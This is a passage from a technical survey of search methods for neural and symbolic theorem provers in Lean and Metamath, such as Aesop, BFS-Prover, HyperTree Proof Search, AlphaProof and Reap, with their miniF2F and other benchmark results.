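The rules above are unsafe, meaning they can turn a provable goal into an unprovable one. Aesop therefore keeps the original goal in its queue to try other rules on it. Users can also mark rules as safe. After a safe rule succeeds, Aesop never returns to the original goal. Splitting "P and Q" is normally safe, since a proof of the whole contains proofs of both parts. But if another rule proves "P and Q" directly and no rule proves P or Q alone, splitting the goal loses the proof. Before trying either kind of rule, Aesop simplifies the goal with normalization rules, which include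 Lean's own simplifier.

Limperg and From tested Aesop on 173 lemmas about lists from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. It proved 109 (63%) alone and 163 (94%) when they carried out the induction steps by hand. They added useful lemmas to the rules as they went, and 48 of the 163 proofs needed extra rules specific to the lemma being proved. Four of the ten lemmas that Aesop failed to prove required a specific object, such as two lists that join to form a given one, which it had no good way to find. Lean took about 2.5 times as long to check the file with Aesop as with efficient handwritten proofs. This slowdown seems acceptable in return for not having to write the proofs, though most of these lemmas are very simple.

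### Goals that share an unknown term

A prover can work on two goals separately only if the proof of one doesn't affect the other. Take the goal 2 ≤ 5 and the rule that a ≤ c follows from a ≤ b and b ≤ c. If the prover applies this rule in Lean without choosing b, it gets the goals 2 ≤ ?z and ?z ≤ 5, where ?z is a metavariable, a placeholder for a value the prover hasn't chosen yet. Goals that share a metavariable are coupled. If the prover closes 2 ≤ ?z using the fact that every number is at most itself, ?z becomes 2, and the other goal becomes 2 ≤ 5, the original goal.

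A tree of whole states needs no special treatment for this, because each state has its own value for ?z. In an AND/OR tree, the prover has to keep the values consistent across branches. There are several ways to do so:

- **Keep coupled goals together.** LeanTree puts them in one node and splits them once the metavariable has a value. *NanoProof* (2026), a more recent prover, also allows nodes with several goals. The number of combinations grows again, but only for coupled goals.
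- **Let the search program decide.** *Pantograph* (2024), an interface between Lean and search programs, reports which goals are coupled. The program can set the two inequalities aside, choose 3 for ?z, and then bring them back as the independent goals 2 ≤ 3 and 3 ≤ 5.
- **Copy goals.** If a rule applied to 2 ≤ ?z sets ?z to 3, Aesop adds 3 ≤ 5 as a subgoal of that rule. A rule that sets ?z to 4 gets the subgoal 4 ≤ 5 instead. A proof of either original goal then includes a proof of the other, so Aesop needs to prove only one of them.

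With depth-first search, a prover could undo a bad value and try another. Best-first search jumps between branches, so it has to keep several values available at once, which it can do by copying goals. Aesop copies a goal without the work already done on it, so it has to apply the same rules again to each copy. Limperg and From conjecture, but have not proved, that with a fair search order their method finds a proof whenever the rules allow one.

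Coupling can also make a safe step unsafe. Suppose the first goal is ?x, with A and B as assumptions, and the second is "B implies ?x", with no assumptions. Closing the first goal with A sets ?x to A, so the second goal becomes "B implies A", which may be unprovable. Closing the first goal with B would have made the second trivial. Aesop therefore treats a safe rule that assigns a metavariable as an unsafe rule with a success probability of 90%.

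In *Nazrin*, Aniva, Oikawa and colleagues (2026) measure the difficulty by the cross-section, the number of goals coupled to a goal and its ancestors. The cross-section is 1 for the goals p and q from "p and q", and 2 for the goals "find a number ?x" and "?x − 2 = 0". Their prover, Nazrin, prioritizes the goal that contains the unknown, since proving it can also determine the unknown. For example, proving ?x ≥ 2 from the fact that every number is at least itself sets ?x to 2.

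### Cycles and equal states

Merging can create cycles. For example, a symmetry tactic turns the goal x = y into y = x and back. In a tree, this produces an endless branch, while in a merged graph it produces two goals with an edge in each direction. The prover must not accept this cycle as a proof. It can prevent this by marking a goal as solved only if some tactic closes it or leaves only goals already marked as solved.

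It is unsafe to delete a tactic just because it closes a cycle. The step from y = x back to x = y is useless if the prover started from x = y, but it may be the right step if another part of the theorem requires y = x.

Graphs can also take longer to update than trees. *Aristotle* (2025), which describes a Lean prover that merges states, reports that the worst-case time for one search step grows with the number of nodes in the whole graph, not just with its depth. The developers saw no bottleneck in practice.

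The prover also has to decide when two states are equal. Comparing their printed text is unreliable because equal goals may use different variable names, and different goals may look the same when printed. Provers use stricter or looser tests:

- *Symbolic Search Is Not Exhausted* (2026) replaces the names of local variables with their positions, so renaming a variable does not create a new state. It keeps the order of the assumptions and the values of local definitions.
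- Aristotle also requires the names to match. This misses some equal states, but it presumably makes it easier to reuse tactics, which often refer to assumptions by name.
- Nazrin ignores names and any goals not coupled to the current one. It also ignores how a side condition was established. Taking the first element of a list requires a proof that the list is not empty, for example, but it doesn't matter which proof.

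If the test for merging goals is too strict, the prover only repeats work, but if it is too loose, the prover can attach a proof to a goal that it does not fit. The kernel would reject that proof, but the prover might already have stopped looking for a valid one. None of these tests appears to merge "a + b = c" with "b + a = c", which an e-graph could do with a rule for reordering sums.

Even a correct test does not guarantee that a tactic will behave the same way in both places. *Aristotle* gives the Aesop tactic as an example, since it uses information from outside the proof state.

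### What the tools have achieved

Splitting a proof into branches makes it harder to check, because a check of the whole proof fails while any branch is unfinished, even if the others are correct. LeanTree therefore checks only what each tactic adds. An older version of the Lean interface it builds on did not use the kernel for these checks, so 12 incorrect proofs that LeanTree's prover found for miniF2F problems passed them. *Reap* (2026), whose learned search a later section covers, replays the chosen tactics from the start and has Lean check the complete proof.

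Kripner and colleagues also converted existing Lean proofs into split form as training data. The conversion produced 74,706 proofs from Mathlib but failed for 23% of the library's tactic proofs. More than a quarter of the problems came from calc and conv, two tactics that change the structure of a proof.

In a small experiment, Llemma-7B, a language model for mathematics, had ten attempts of up to 25 tactics at each miniF2F test problem. It solved 18.4% of the problems when it was given the current proof state before each tactic, and 5.3% when it was not. It solved 9.6% when it wrote whole proofs at once. Access to the proof state clearly helped this model, but each attempt followed a single line of tactics, so the experiment provides little evidence about the benefit of splitting goals.

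In Pantograph's main experiment, GPT-4o wrote proof sketches for miniF2F problems, and Aesop and two other tactics tried to fill the gaps. This solved 14.7% of the test problems with one sketch per problem and 28.4% with three. This experiment doesn't test tree search either, so the argument for splitting rests more on the counts above than on the two experiments.

Nazrin reduces the number of tactics to consider for each goal. Many Lean tactics accept arbitrary terms as arguments, so a goal can have infinitely many possible next steps. Nazrin instead uses a small set of atomic tactics, each with finitely many options. The set is designed to be able to prove anything provable in Lean, but it makes proofs longer. Nazrin also cannot supply an arbitrary number when it has to prove that a suitable one exists, so it often has to leave the number open and deal with coupled goals.

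Aniva and colleagues tried to convert the proofs of 170,180 theorems from Lean's standard library and Mathlib into atomic tactics, and succeeded for about 58%. They then trained a graph neural network, Nazrin, on some of these proofs and tested it on theorems that come later in the libraries. Nazrin proved 57% of a sample from the standard library and 34% in a test on Mathlib, with a limit of 15 seconds per theorem. Its success rate in ordinary use would probably be lower, because the test theorems seem to come from the 58% with converted proofs and Nazrin received exactly the premises it needed. It did prove some theorems that Aesop could not and some that grind could not, and it is small enough to run on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor.

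### Graphs that only advise the search

Some provers use a graph to help choose the next step, and keep the record of steps already taken outside that graph.

*Automating Mathematical Proof Generation Using Large Language Model Agents and Knowledge Graphs* (Li, Fu et al., 2025) describes KG-Prover, which uses a graph of mathematical knowledge. The graph's 60,535 nodes are definitions, theorems and proofs from the website ProofWiki, and its 305,452 edges come from links between the pages. KG-Prover finds the nodes whose text is most similar to the problem and gives them to a language model, which writes an informal proof. A second model translates this proof into Lean. If the attempt fails, KG-Prover follows links to neighboring nodes and tries again, making at most three attempts.

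On miniF2F, six language models solved an average of 22.6% of the problems without the graph, 26.2% with ordinary text retrieval, and 30.6% with the graph. Li and colleagues ran each test only once. The graph did not always beat ordinary retrieval. On MUSTARDSAUCE, a set of problems generated by GPT-4, the smallest model did slightly worse with the graph. The average with the graph on miniF2F was 24.4% after one attempt, so much of the final score depended on retries. Retries bring in more of the graph, but they also give the models another chance.

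Pri-TPG, a geometry prover by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Structural Priors for Geometry Theorem Prediction*, uses a graph of which theorems tend to follow which. An edge from theorem u to theorem v means that, in an earlier solution, u established something that v needed. For each new problem, Pri-TPG works as follows:

1. It finds similar solved problems, up to 200 in the main tests, and combines their graphs. An edge that occurs in more of these problems gets a higher weight.
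2. At each step, a symbolic solver removes theorems that do not fit the facts established so far. Pri-TPG also removes theorems that do not come after the last one used in the graph.
3. It ranks the remaining theorems, and a language model chooses one from a list of about 30. The full library has about 300.
4. The solver applies the theorem and adds the new facts.

Choosing from 30 theorems instead of 300 at each of five steps reduces the number of possible sequences by a factor of 100,000. With GPT-5.2, Pri-TPG solved 89.3% of the 1,400 test problems in the FormalGeo7K collection, slightly more than the 88.4% solved by the best solver trained for the task. With the smaller GPT-5 mini, it solved 26.3% when choosing from the whole library, 72.6% when retrieval narrowed the list, and 84.4% when it also had the precedence graph. Most of the gain therefore came from having fewer theorems to choose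 from, and a smaller part from knowing their usual order.

This pruning can discard a theorem the proof needs, because the language model receives only theorems used in similar problems. With 15 similar problems instead of 200, GPT-5 mini's score fell from 84.4% to 71.9%. On the 60 hardest problems, which take at least 11 theorems, Pri-TPG with GPT-5.2 solved 30%, while the best trained solver solved 56.7%. Zhao and colleagues attribute Pri-TPG's low score partly to the graph, which mainly shows which theorem tends to come next and gives little help in planning a long proof.

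## Best-first search over a language model's proposals

A language model can write tactics that no fixed list contains. In the proof language Metamath, every step applies an axiom or an earlier theorem. To prove 3 + 2 = 5, a prover can use the rule that A = C follows from A = B and B = C, but it has to supply the middle term B, which could be any term. A good choice is 4 + 1, because Metamath defines 5 as 4 + 1. GPT-f, which Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever presented in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020), uses a language model to propose such terms and a best-first search to choose which proposals to follow up.

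### Proposing and checking tactics

The search puts the original goal in a queue and then repeats these steps:

1. Take the proof state with the best score from the queue.
2. Give its text to the language model and sample several tactics.
3. Run each tactic in the proof assistant and drop those that fail.
4. If a tactic leaves no open goals, stop. The tactics on the path to this point form a proof.
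5. Otherwise, score the new states and add them to the queue.

An expansion is one round of these steps. GPT-f samples 32 tactics per expansion and normally stops after 128 expansions. It stores each goal separately, so a proof is complete only when GPT-f has closed every subgoal of the tactics used in that proof.

The loop also works with other search orders. *LeanDojo-v2* (2026), a toolkit for Lean, takes tactics from a fine-tuned model or an online service and offers depth-first search and Monte Carlo tree search. Best-first search is popular partly because it can score states using the probabilities of the proposed tactics, so it needs no second model.

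### Scoring a path

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) it writes, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the tactic. The usual score of a state is the sum of the log probabilities of all tactics that led to it. This sum is never positive, and the search first expands the state whose score is closest to zero, which is the one reached by the most probable path.

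Every additional tactic lowers the sum, so the search favors short paths. A path of one tactic with a probability of 0.1 scores −2.30, while a path of four tactics with a probability of 0.5 each scores −2.77, although each of the four is five times as probable. GPT-f's search therefore tends toward breadth-first. In the extreme case where every state has exactly two possible tactics with a probability of 0.5 each, the search expands all 511 states on the first nine levels before any on the tenth, so with a limit of 600 expansions it never gets past the tenth level.

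BFS-Prover, which Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *BFS-Prover*, developed at ByteDance, corrects for this by dividing the sum by a power of the path length L:

score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L^α

With α = 0 this is the ordinary sum, and with α = 1 it is the average per tactic. The two paths from the example then score as follows:

| α | One tactic, probability 0.1 | Four tactics, probability 0.5 each |
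|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.30 | −2.77 |
| 0.5 | −2.30 | −1.39 |
| 1 | −2.30 | −0.69 |
| 2 | −2.30 | −0.17 |

The original BFS-Prover uses values of α between 0 and 1. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL…* (Xin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a length normalization factor of 2.0 for the successor, BFS-Prover-V2. If this is the same exponent, the newer search favors depth and behaves more like depth-first search. For example, a path of four tactics with a probability of 0.1 each would score −0.58, better than the −0.69 of a single tactic with a probability of 0.5.

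Tactics also differ in length. A tactic of ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a probability of only 0.35, so it ranks below a one-token tactic with a probability of 0.5. Some provers therefore average the log probabilities of each tactic's tokens, which gives −0.11 for the long tactic and −0.69 for the short one. Adding up these averages along the path still puts long proofs at a disadvantage.

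Log-probabilities are a poor way to rank states when the model writes down its thoughts before each tactic. *Lean-STaR* (2024) reports that best-first search performed badly with such a model, so its prover samples tactics without ranking states in a queue. This is probably because the same thought can be worded in many ways, so the probability of one wording is weak evidence of the quality of the tactic that follows.

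### From GPT-f to planned searches

GPT-f proved 56.2% of a held-out set of Metamath theorems, with up to 32 searches per theorem and 256 expansions per search. The best earlier system had proved about 21% in a similar test. Much of GPT-f's score depended on repeating the search. On a separate validation set, it proved 42.9% of the theorems with two searches each and 56.5% with 32. Even the smaller standard test, with four searches of 128 expansions, took about one GPU-hour per theorem.

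ReProver, from *LeanDojo* (2023), runs the same kind of search in Lean but first looks for useful theorems in the library. On average, about 33,000 theorems and definitions are available for a proof. A small model retrieves the 100 that best match the current proof state, and ReProver adds as many of them to the prompt as fit. With ten minutes per theorem, it proved 51.2% of a test set from Mathlib, compared with 47.6% without retrieval. On a harder test set, in which every human proof used at least one theorem or definition that no training proof used, it proved 26.3% with retrieval and 23.2% without. When GPT-4 proposed the tactics instead, the search proved 29.0% of the first set and 7.4% of the second.

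BFS-Prover keeps the search simple and relies on better training. It uses expert iteration, in which a prover searches for proofs, trains on those it finds, and searches again with the improved model. In each round, BFS-Prover first sets aside the problems it can solve with only the model's most likely tactics, so that training concentrates on harder ones. It also uses direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model to prefer a tactic that led to a proof over one that Lean rejected in the same state. The proofs it found became longer on average during training, according to ByteDance Seed's *New SOTA in Formal Mathematical Reasoning! BFS-Prover Model Now Open Sourced* (2025).

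BFS-Prover-V2 trains on about three million problems and runs roughly ten million searches in each round. It can also use a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a planner:

1. The planner proposes a list of intermediate statements, written in Lean.
2. Several provers search separately for a proof of the first statement. As soon as one succeeds, the others stop.
3. The proved statement becomes an assumption that the provers can use for the later statements and the theorem itself.
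4. If the provers use up their budget on a statement, the planner receives the list of statements proved so far and revises the plan, often by splitting the difficult statement into smaller ones.

All provers work on the same statement before moving to the next, because a proof of a later statement would be wasted if the plan changed. A shared cache records the proofs and the status of each statement. A false statement from the planner only slows the search, since the provers have to prove every statement they use.

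The larger BFS-Prover-V2 model, with 32 billion parameters, solved 86.1% of miniF2F's test problems without the planner and 95.1% with it, a difference of 22 problems. Splitting the theorem may not account for the whole gain, because Gemini also contributes its own mathematical knowledge and both scores combine several runs instead of using one fixed budget.

Working step by step can also produce much shorter proofs. In one miniF2F problem, f(n) is defined as n − 3 for n ≥ 1000 and as f(f(n + 5)) for smaller n, and the goal is to prove that f(84) = 997. BFS-Prover-V2 proved this with a single call to Lean's simplifier, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which writes whole proofs at once, needed more than 2,000 lines. Xin, Zheng and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the difference, so it is probably not typical.

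*Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (Simon, Eble and Radons, 2026) proposes a planner that writes ordinary text instead of Lean statements. A single model writes a one-sentence idea, expands it into a detailed plan, and then proposes tactics with both in its prompt, along with a warning that the plan may be partly wrong. If the first search fails, a second one starts with a new plan. Each search allows up to 100 expansions with 32 tactics each, and scores a path by summing the per-token averages of its tactics.

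The search also merges repeated states. When a tactic leads to a known state, the program adds an edge to the existing node but does not update that node's score. A state first reached by an unlikely path therefore stays far back in the queue, even if the search later finds a much likelier path to it. Merging assumes that the model would propose the same tactics however the search reached the state. This is true here because the prompt contains only the original goal, the plan and the current state. It would not be true of InternLM2.5-StepProver (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), whose prompt also includes the earlier tactics. Simon and colleagues have not yet tested their method, so it is an example of a current design but does not show that the design works well.

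### What the search discards

The proof assistant does most of the visible pruning. Dropping a tactic that fails is safe in principle, because it cannot be a step in a proof from that state, but the search loses the whole tactic even if the only mistake is a misspelled theorem name. The program that connects the model to the proof assistant can also make errors. According to *LeanDojo*, an earlier tool for Lean wrongly rejected 21.1% of correct human proofs, and LeanDojo reduced this to 1.4%.

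Removing duplicate tactics is normally safe too, because running the same text twice on the same state should give the same result. Time limits are unsafe, since a slow tactic may be the right one, but without them a few slow tactics can use up the budget. Simon and colleagues allow 300 seconds per tactic and nominally 600 seconds for the whole search, so two tactics that reach the limit could use all of it.

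The most serious loss occurs when the model fails to propose a necessary tactic, which is harder to see because the search never tries it. If a necessary tactic has a 5% chance of appearing in each sample, the search misses it 19% of the time with 32 samples and 90% of the time with two. If a proof needs five such tactics, a search with two samples per state has about a 1 in 113,000 chance of sampling all five. Even with 2,048 independent searches, the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 2%.

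Sampling more tactics per expansion adds more states to the queue, and GPT-f's developers warn that too many samples may hurt performance because their scoring already favors breadth. In its main test, BFS-Prover samples only two tactics per expansion and runs 2,048 separate searches. BFS-Prover-V2 samples three tactics at a temperature of 1.3. Temperatures above 1 make the samples more random by raising the probability of unlikely tokens.

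With random sampling, a new search can find a tactic that an earlier one missed. With unlimited searches, the prover would eventually try every tactic to which the model assigns a nonzero probability. The search by Simon and colleagues chooses its 32 tactics deterministically, so a second search would propose the same tactics again unless it had a new plan.

### Does best-first search need a value function?

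When ByteDance released BFS-Prover, many of the strongest Lean provers used Monte Carlo tree search or a value function, often called a critic. ByteDance Seed announced that its result "proves for the first time" that a simple best-first search can outperform these methods. The published paper more cautiously calls the results competitive and says they challenge the perceived need for complex search.

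The main evidence is a comparison on miniF2F. Each budget gives the number of searches, the number of tactics per expansion and the maximum number of expansions per search:

| Prover | Guidance | Budget | Maximum number of tactics | Test problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | Log-probabilities in half the searches, critic in the other half | 256 × 32 × 600 | 4.9 million | 65.9% |
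| HunyuanProver | Critic | 600 × 8 × 400 | 1.9 million | 68.4% |
| BFS-Prover | Log-probabilities with length normalization | 2,048 × 2 × 600 | 2.5 million | 70.8% |

Further runs raised BFS-Prover's total to 73.0%. ByteDance also compares it with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which solved 63.5% with Monte Carlo tree search. But that system's budget counts generated proofs, while BFS-Prover's counts single tactics.

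These results show that a prover without a critic could beat the best provers that had one, but the search method may not be the reason, because the systems also differ in their language models, training problems and training methods. BFS-Prover led HunyuanProver by about six problems, which better training could easily explain. The 7-billion-parameter version of BFS-Prover-V2 solved 82.4% without its planner, while the first version, at the same size, solved 73.0%. Both use best-first search, although with different settings, so most of the 9.4-point gain probably comes from training. That gain is larger than the gap between any two provers in the table.

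A fairer test would use the same language model with and without a critic. Wu and colleagues did this with InternLM2.5-StepProver. They trained the critic on pairs of states, teaching it to prefer states closer to the end of a successful proof, and states on a successful path over alternatives that led nowhere. They then replaced half of the ordinary searches with critic-guided ones:

| Searches per problem | Log-probabilities only | Half with the critic |
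|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.6% | 58.5% |
| 16 | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| 64 | 59.2% | 63.8% |
| 256 | 59.4% | 65.9% |

With the critic, 16 searches solved more problems than 256 without it. The searches without the critic solved almost no additional problems after the first 64, which suggests that they kept finding the same short proofs. During training, their proofs averaged 1.66 steps, compared with 4.44 for critic-guided searches.

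The benefit had been smaller for GPT-f in 2020. After two rounds of further training, its larger model proved 47.2% of the validation theorems with a value function and 43.2% without one. The value function estimates the chance of proving each goal and multiplies the estimates for all subgoals of the same tactic. If one subgoal has a 90% chance and the other a 10% chance, both get a score of 0.09, so the search avoids spending time on an easy subgoal when the other probably can't be proved. Log-probabilities cannot make this distinction, because they depend only on the tactics that led to the subgoals.

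A value function did better in both experiments, but neither shows that one would improve a search like BFS-Prover's. They did not include its adjustable length normalization or its training on rejected tactics, which might have reduced the value function's advantage. Wu and colleagues also did not report a test with the critic guiding every search, so some of their gain may come from combining two search orders, as it does when a saturation prover alternates between age and weight. A critic also takes computing time, which a budget counted in tactics does not include.

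*MPS-Prover* (2025) reports that critics can also lead the search into states from which no proof is possible. Its prover therefore keeps up to four new states at each expansion. The critic selects one, and simple rules, such as preferring fewer case splits, select the others. Xin, Zheng and colleagues list it as solving 72.5% of the miniF2F problems with a budget of 1.6 million tactics, more than BFS-Prover solved with 2.5 million. This comparison has the same weakness as ByteDance's, because the two provers use different language models.

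## Monte Carlo tree search with learned value estimates

A best-first search usually scores a state once, when it first reaches it, and doesn't change that score in light of later results. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) updates its scores during the search. It records the results found below each tactic, and divides its time between tactics that have scored well so far and tactics it has rarely tried.

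The method comes from programs that play games. Early versions estimated a position's value by playing random games from it to the end, which explains the name. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, replaced the random games with a neural network's estimate, and most provers in this section do the same. The connection prover rlCoP was an early success for this kind of learned guidance. According to *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving*, it solved over 40% more problems than a baseline prover within the same number of inferences.

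### One simulation

A search consists of many simulations, each with four steps:

1. **Selection.** Start from the original theorem and follow the tactic with the highest current score at each state, until you reach a state that has no tactics yet.
2. **Expansion.** The policy proposes tactics for this state. The proof assistant runs them, and each one that succeeds adds a new state to the tree.
3. **Evaluation.** The value function estimates how promising the selected state is, for example as a chance of success or as a number of tactics still needed.
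4. **Backup.** The search returns along the path to the root. It includes the new estimate in the average of every tactic on the path and adds one to each tactic's visit count.

Most provers select tactics with a version of the PUCT formula, which AlphaZero also used. The score of tactic a in state s is

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

- Q(s, a) is the average value of all simulations that went through the tactic.
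- P(s, a) is the probability that the policy gives the tactic.
- N(s) counts the visits to the state, and N(s, a) counts those that continued with this tactic.
- c sets how much the search explores.

The second part of the formula is a bonus for exploration. It shrinks each time the search tries the tactic and slowly grows while the search tries others, so no proposed tactic has to wait forever. Here is an example with c = 1 and a state with 16 visits, the first of which generated the tactics:

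| Tactic | P | Visits | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 11 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The search continues with A. If this visit and the next both return a value of 0, A's score drops to 0.44 while B's rises to 0.45, and the search switches to B.

The settings can change this behavior a great deal. In *Reap*, an open-source prover for Lean, they lead the search to follow one line deeply at first and spread out later. Reap's value function predicts how many more tactics a proof needs, and the search converts n remaining tactics into a Q of 0.99^n, which is 0.90 for ten tactics and 0.82 for twenty. A tactic without visits starts with a Q of 0. Reap's c grows with the number of visits, from about 0.002 at a new state to about 1.3 after 8,192 visits. Suppose a state has six equally probable tactics,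 and the first one the search tries seems to be ten tactics away from a proof. By the formula, the search will try a second tactic only after about 700 visits to that state.

Reap also makes little use of the exact probabilities, because its temperature setting of 150 nearly evens them out. A tactic 100 million times less likely than another gets a weight only about 12% lower. How often the model proposes a tactic matters more, because Reap adds up the weights of all samples that lead to the same state.

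### When to ask for new tactics

A chess position has a fixed list of legal moves, but a proof state has no such list. If the model's first six suggestions do not include the tactic the proof needs, revisiting those six cannot help. Progressive sampling deals with this by asking the model again at states that the search visits often. Reap takes the rule from AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind prover that Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) present in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. The search asks for new tactics whenever

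M(s) ≤ C · N(s)^α

where M(s) is the number of times it has already asked at this state.

Reap uses C = 0.05 and α = 0.6, and requests six tactics at a time. It makes its first request on the first visit to a state, its second after about 150 visits and its third after about 470. At the root, which all 8,192 simulations of a search pass through, the model receives 12 requests and proposes up to 72 tactics. If each sample has a 5% chance of being the tactic a proof needs, six samples miss it 74% of the time and 72 miss it 2% of the time. AlphaProof has the same α but a C of 0.01, so it would make its second request only after about 2,150 visits. For most states, both provers therefore use only one batch of six tactics.

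### Values at an AND node

When a tactic leaves several subgoals, the search needs a rule for combining their values. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* multiplies the subgoals' estimated chances of success, as GPT-f does. Reap estimates how many tactics each subgoal still needs and takes the largest number among the unsolved ones. The two rules can disagree:

| Tactic | Subgoals it leaves | Chance of solving each | Tactics needed for each | Product of chances | Hardest subgoal |
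|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 50% | 10 | 0.50 | 10 tactics |
| T | 3 | 70% | 8 | 0.34 | 8 tactics |

A search that multiplies the subgoals' value estimates would rank S higher, while one that uses the estimate for the hardest subgoal would rank T higher, even though T's three subgoals need 24 tactics in total.

Multiplying the chances assumes that they are independent, and it gives low values to tactics that produce many subgoals. A split into 20 easy cases, each with a 95% chance, gets a value of only 0.36. The other rule treats the same split as no harder than a single case. This makes sense if the goal is to keep the longest branch of the proof short, but it underestimates the work for a search that must go through the cases one after another.

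According to Chen and Jiang (2026) in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, AlphaProof also uses the longest branch. At an AND node, both AlphaProof and Reap prioritize the subgoal that looks hardest. If it turns out to be impossible, the search has spent little time on the others. HyperTree Proof Search instead enters all subgoals in the same simulation. Each simulation therefore selects a whole partial proof, and solving its open goals would prove the theorem. Its developers at Meta consider this computationally feasible because most tactics leave only one or two subgoals, while a goal may have dozens of tactics.

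### HyperTree Proof Search

Meta's prover samples between 8 and 48 tactics when it expands a goal and does not sample again. If the proof assistant rejects all of them, the search marks the goal as invalid and removes the tactics that led to it. This pruning is unsafe because the model may have missed a tactic that works. To compensate, the prover draws the number of samples, the temperature and other settings at random for each search, so a later attempt at the same theorem explores differently.

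In Metamath, Meta's prover proved 61.2% of the test theorems after training only on human proofs, with up to 10,000 expansions per search and 32 searches per theorem. GPT-f had proved 56.2%. The search probably accounts for some of the improvement, but the two models had also trained on different texts. Meta then trained the prover on its own searches, updating the models every five minutes, which raised the result to 72.4%. In Lean, the prover solved 41.0% of the miniF2F test problems with 64 searches, compared with 36.6% for GPT-f. Training this version took 1,360 GPU-days.

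AlphaZero's training method needed changes to work well for theorem proving. AlphaZero trains its policy to imitate the choices that its search favored, whether or not they led to a win. Meta tried this in Equations, a simple environment for proving identities and inequalities, and the prover solved 37.5% of a set of identities from mathematics books. It solved 78.1% when it learned only from the shortest proof of each goal it had solved. The likely reason is that a search can repeatedly visit tactics that never contribute to a proof, and a model would learn to repeat the detours in long proofs. The best version in Equations found a 117-step proof of an identity for tan(3x).

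### Searching for new states

Xin, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, combine MCTS with a model that writes whole proofs, and they do without a trained value function. Each simulation works as follows:

1. The search selects a state anywhere in the tree, not only at the end of a branch.
2. The model receives the proof up to that point, with the current proof state as a comment, and writes the rest.
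3. Lean checks the result. If there is an error, the search cuts the proof at the first one and discards what follows.
4. The tactics before the error become a chain of new states in the tree.

This search gets a reward of 1 when a simulation adds at least one new state to the tree, and 0 otherwise. A reward for finished proofs could not guide it, because the search ends at the first finished proof. Rewarding new states steers the search away from places where the model keeps writing the same thing in different words. New states become rarer as the tree grows, so the search gives recent rewards more weight than old ones.

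The search helped only with large budgets. With 3,200 generated proofs per problem, it solved 55.0% of the miniF2F test problems, and independent sampling from the same model solved 54.9%. With 16 runs of 6,400 proofs each, the search solved 62.7% and sampling solved 60.2%, a difference of about six problems. Removing either the novelty reward or the comments that describe the proof state lowered the search's result to 61.1%, so both seem to matter. But the differences at this budget are only a few problems each, and Xin and colleagues give no margin of error for them. Their best result, 63.5%, took more than 200,000 generated proofs per problem.

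### AlphaProof and training at test time

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters, according to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues. Chen and Jiang give 30 billion, apparently by mistake. AlphaProof trained on about 80 million problems, by Chen and Jiang's count, which a language model had translated into Lean. A bad translation is still useful for practice, because AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them. Its first search on a problem is limited to 250 simulations. Each failure raises the limit by 17%, up to 16,000 simulations after 27 failures, so most of the computing time goes to problems that are hard but may be solvable.

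For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues to train after it has seen the problem. A language model writes a large number of variants, such as special cases and generalizations. AlphaProof then tries to prove these variants and the original, trains on the proofs it finds, and tries again, often for days. Hubert and colleagues report the results by subject. A TPU is Google's chip for running neural networks:

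| Problems | Search, 2 TPU-minutes | Search, 12 TPU-hours | Training at test time, 50 TPU-days | Training at test time, 500 TPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO algebra | 44.8% | 53.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| IMO number theory | 38.6% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| IMO combinatorics | 11.2% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 20.3% |
| Putnam algebra | 26.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% | 61.5% |
| Putnam analysis | 40.1% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 64.3% |

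AlphaProof gains only two or three percentage points in analysis and combinatorics when the budget grows 360-fold between the first two columns. Training at test time then adds more in both subjects. The figures do not include an ordinary search with 50 TPU-days, so they do not show how much of this further gain comes from the training and how much from a budget 100 times larger. The small gains from the first increase suggest that search alone was finding few new approaches, at least in these two subjects.

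AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), including the hardest problem of the competition. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together solved four of the six problems, reaching silver-medal level.

### Sharing values in a graph

When a tree stores the same state twice, the search has to learn the value of each copy separately. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, merges the copies, so 30 visits by one route and 20 by the other give one estimate based on 50. Updates can take longer, however, because a new estimate affects every state that leads to the merged state, not just those on the latest path.

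Other provers merge fewer states or update less of the graph. HyperTree Proof Search also merges equal goals, but it updates only the partial proof it has just selected. It removes any tactic that would create a cycle, which can make it miss a valid proof. Reap keeps a tree, merging equal states only if they have the same parent, and drops tactics that return to a state already on the current path.

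Aristotle solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. It also used a separate geometry program and a language model that suggested lemmas, so it is hard to tell from this result how much the graph helped.

### Smaller trees and bigger tactics

Reap is the most useful of these systems for studying the search, because its developers logged every tactic call and tested several parts separately. It runs inside Lean as a tactic and uses Reaper-1, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that acts as both policy and value function. With 32 searches of up to 8,192 simulations, it solved 195 of the 244 miniF2F test problems (79.9%), using about 24 GPU-minutes per problem. Its reinforcement learning took 60 GPU-days, a small fraction of what Meta had needed. But it solved only 21 of 660 PutnamBench problems, and some small models that write whole proofs did better on miniF2F. Pythagoras-Prover, with 4 billion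 parameters, solved 86.1% in 32 attempts, though one of its attempts is not equivalent to one of Reap's searches.

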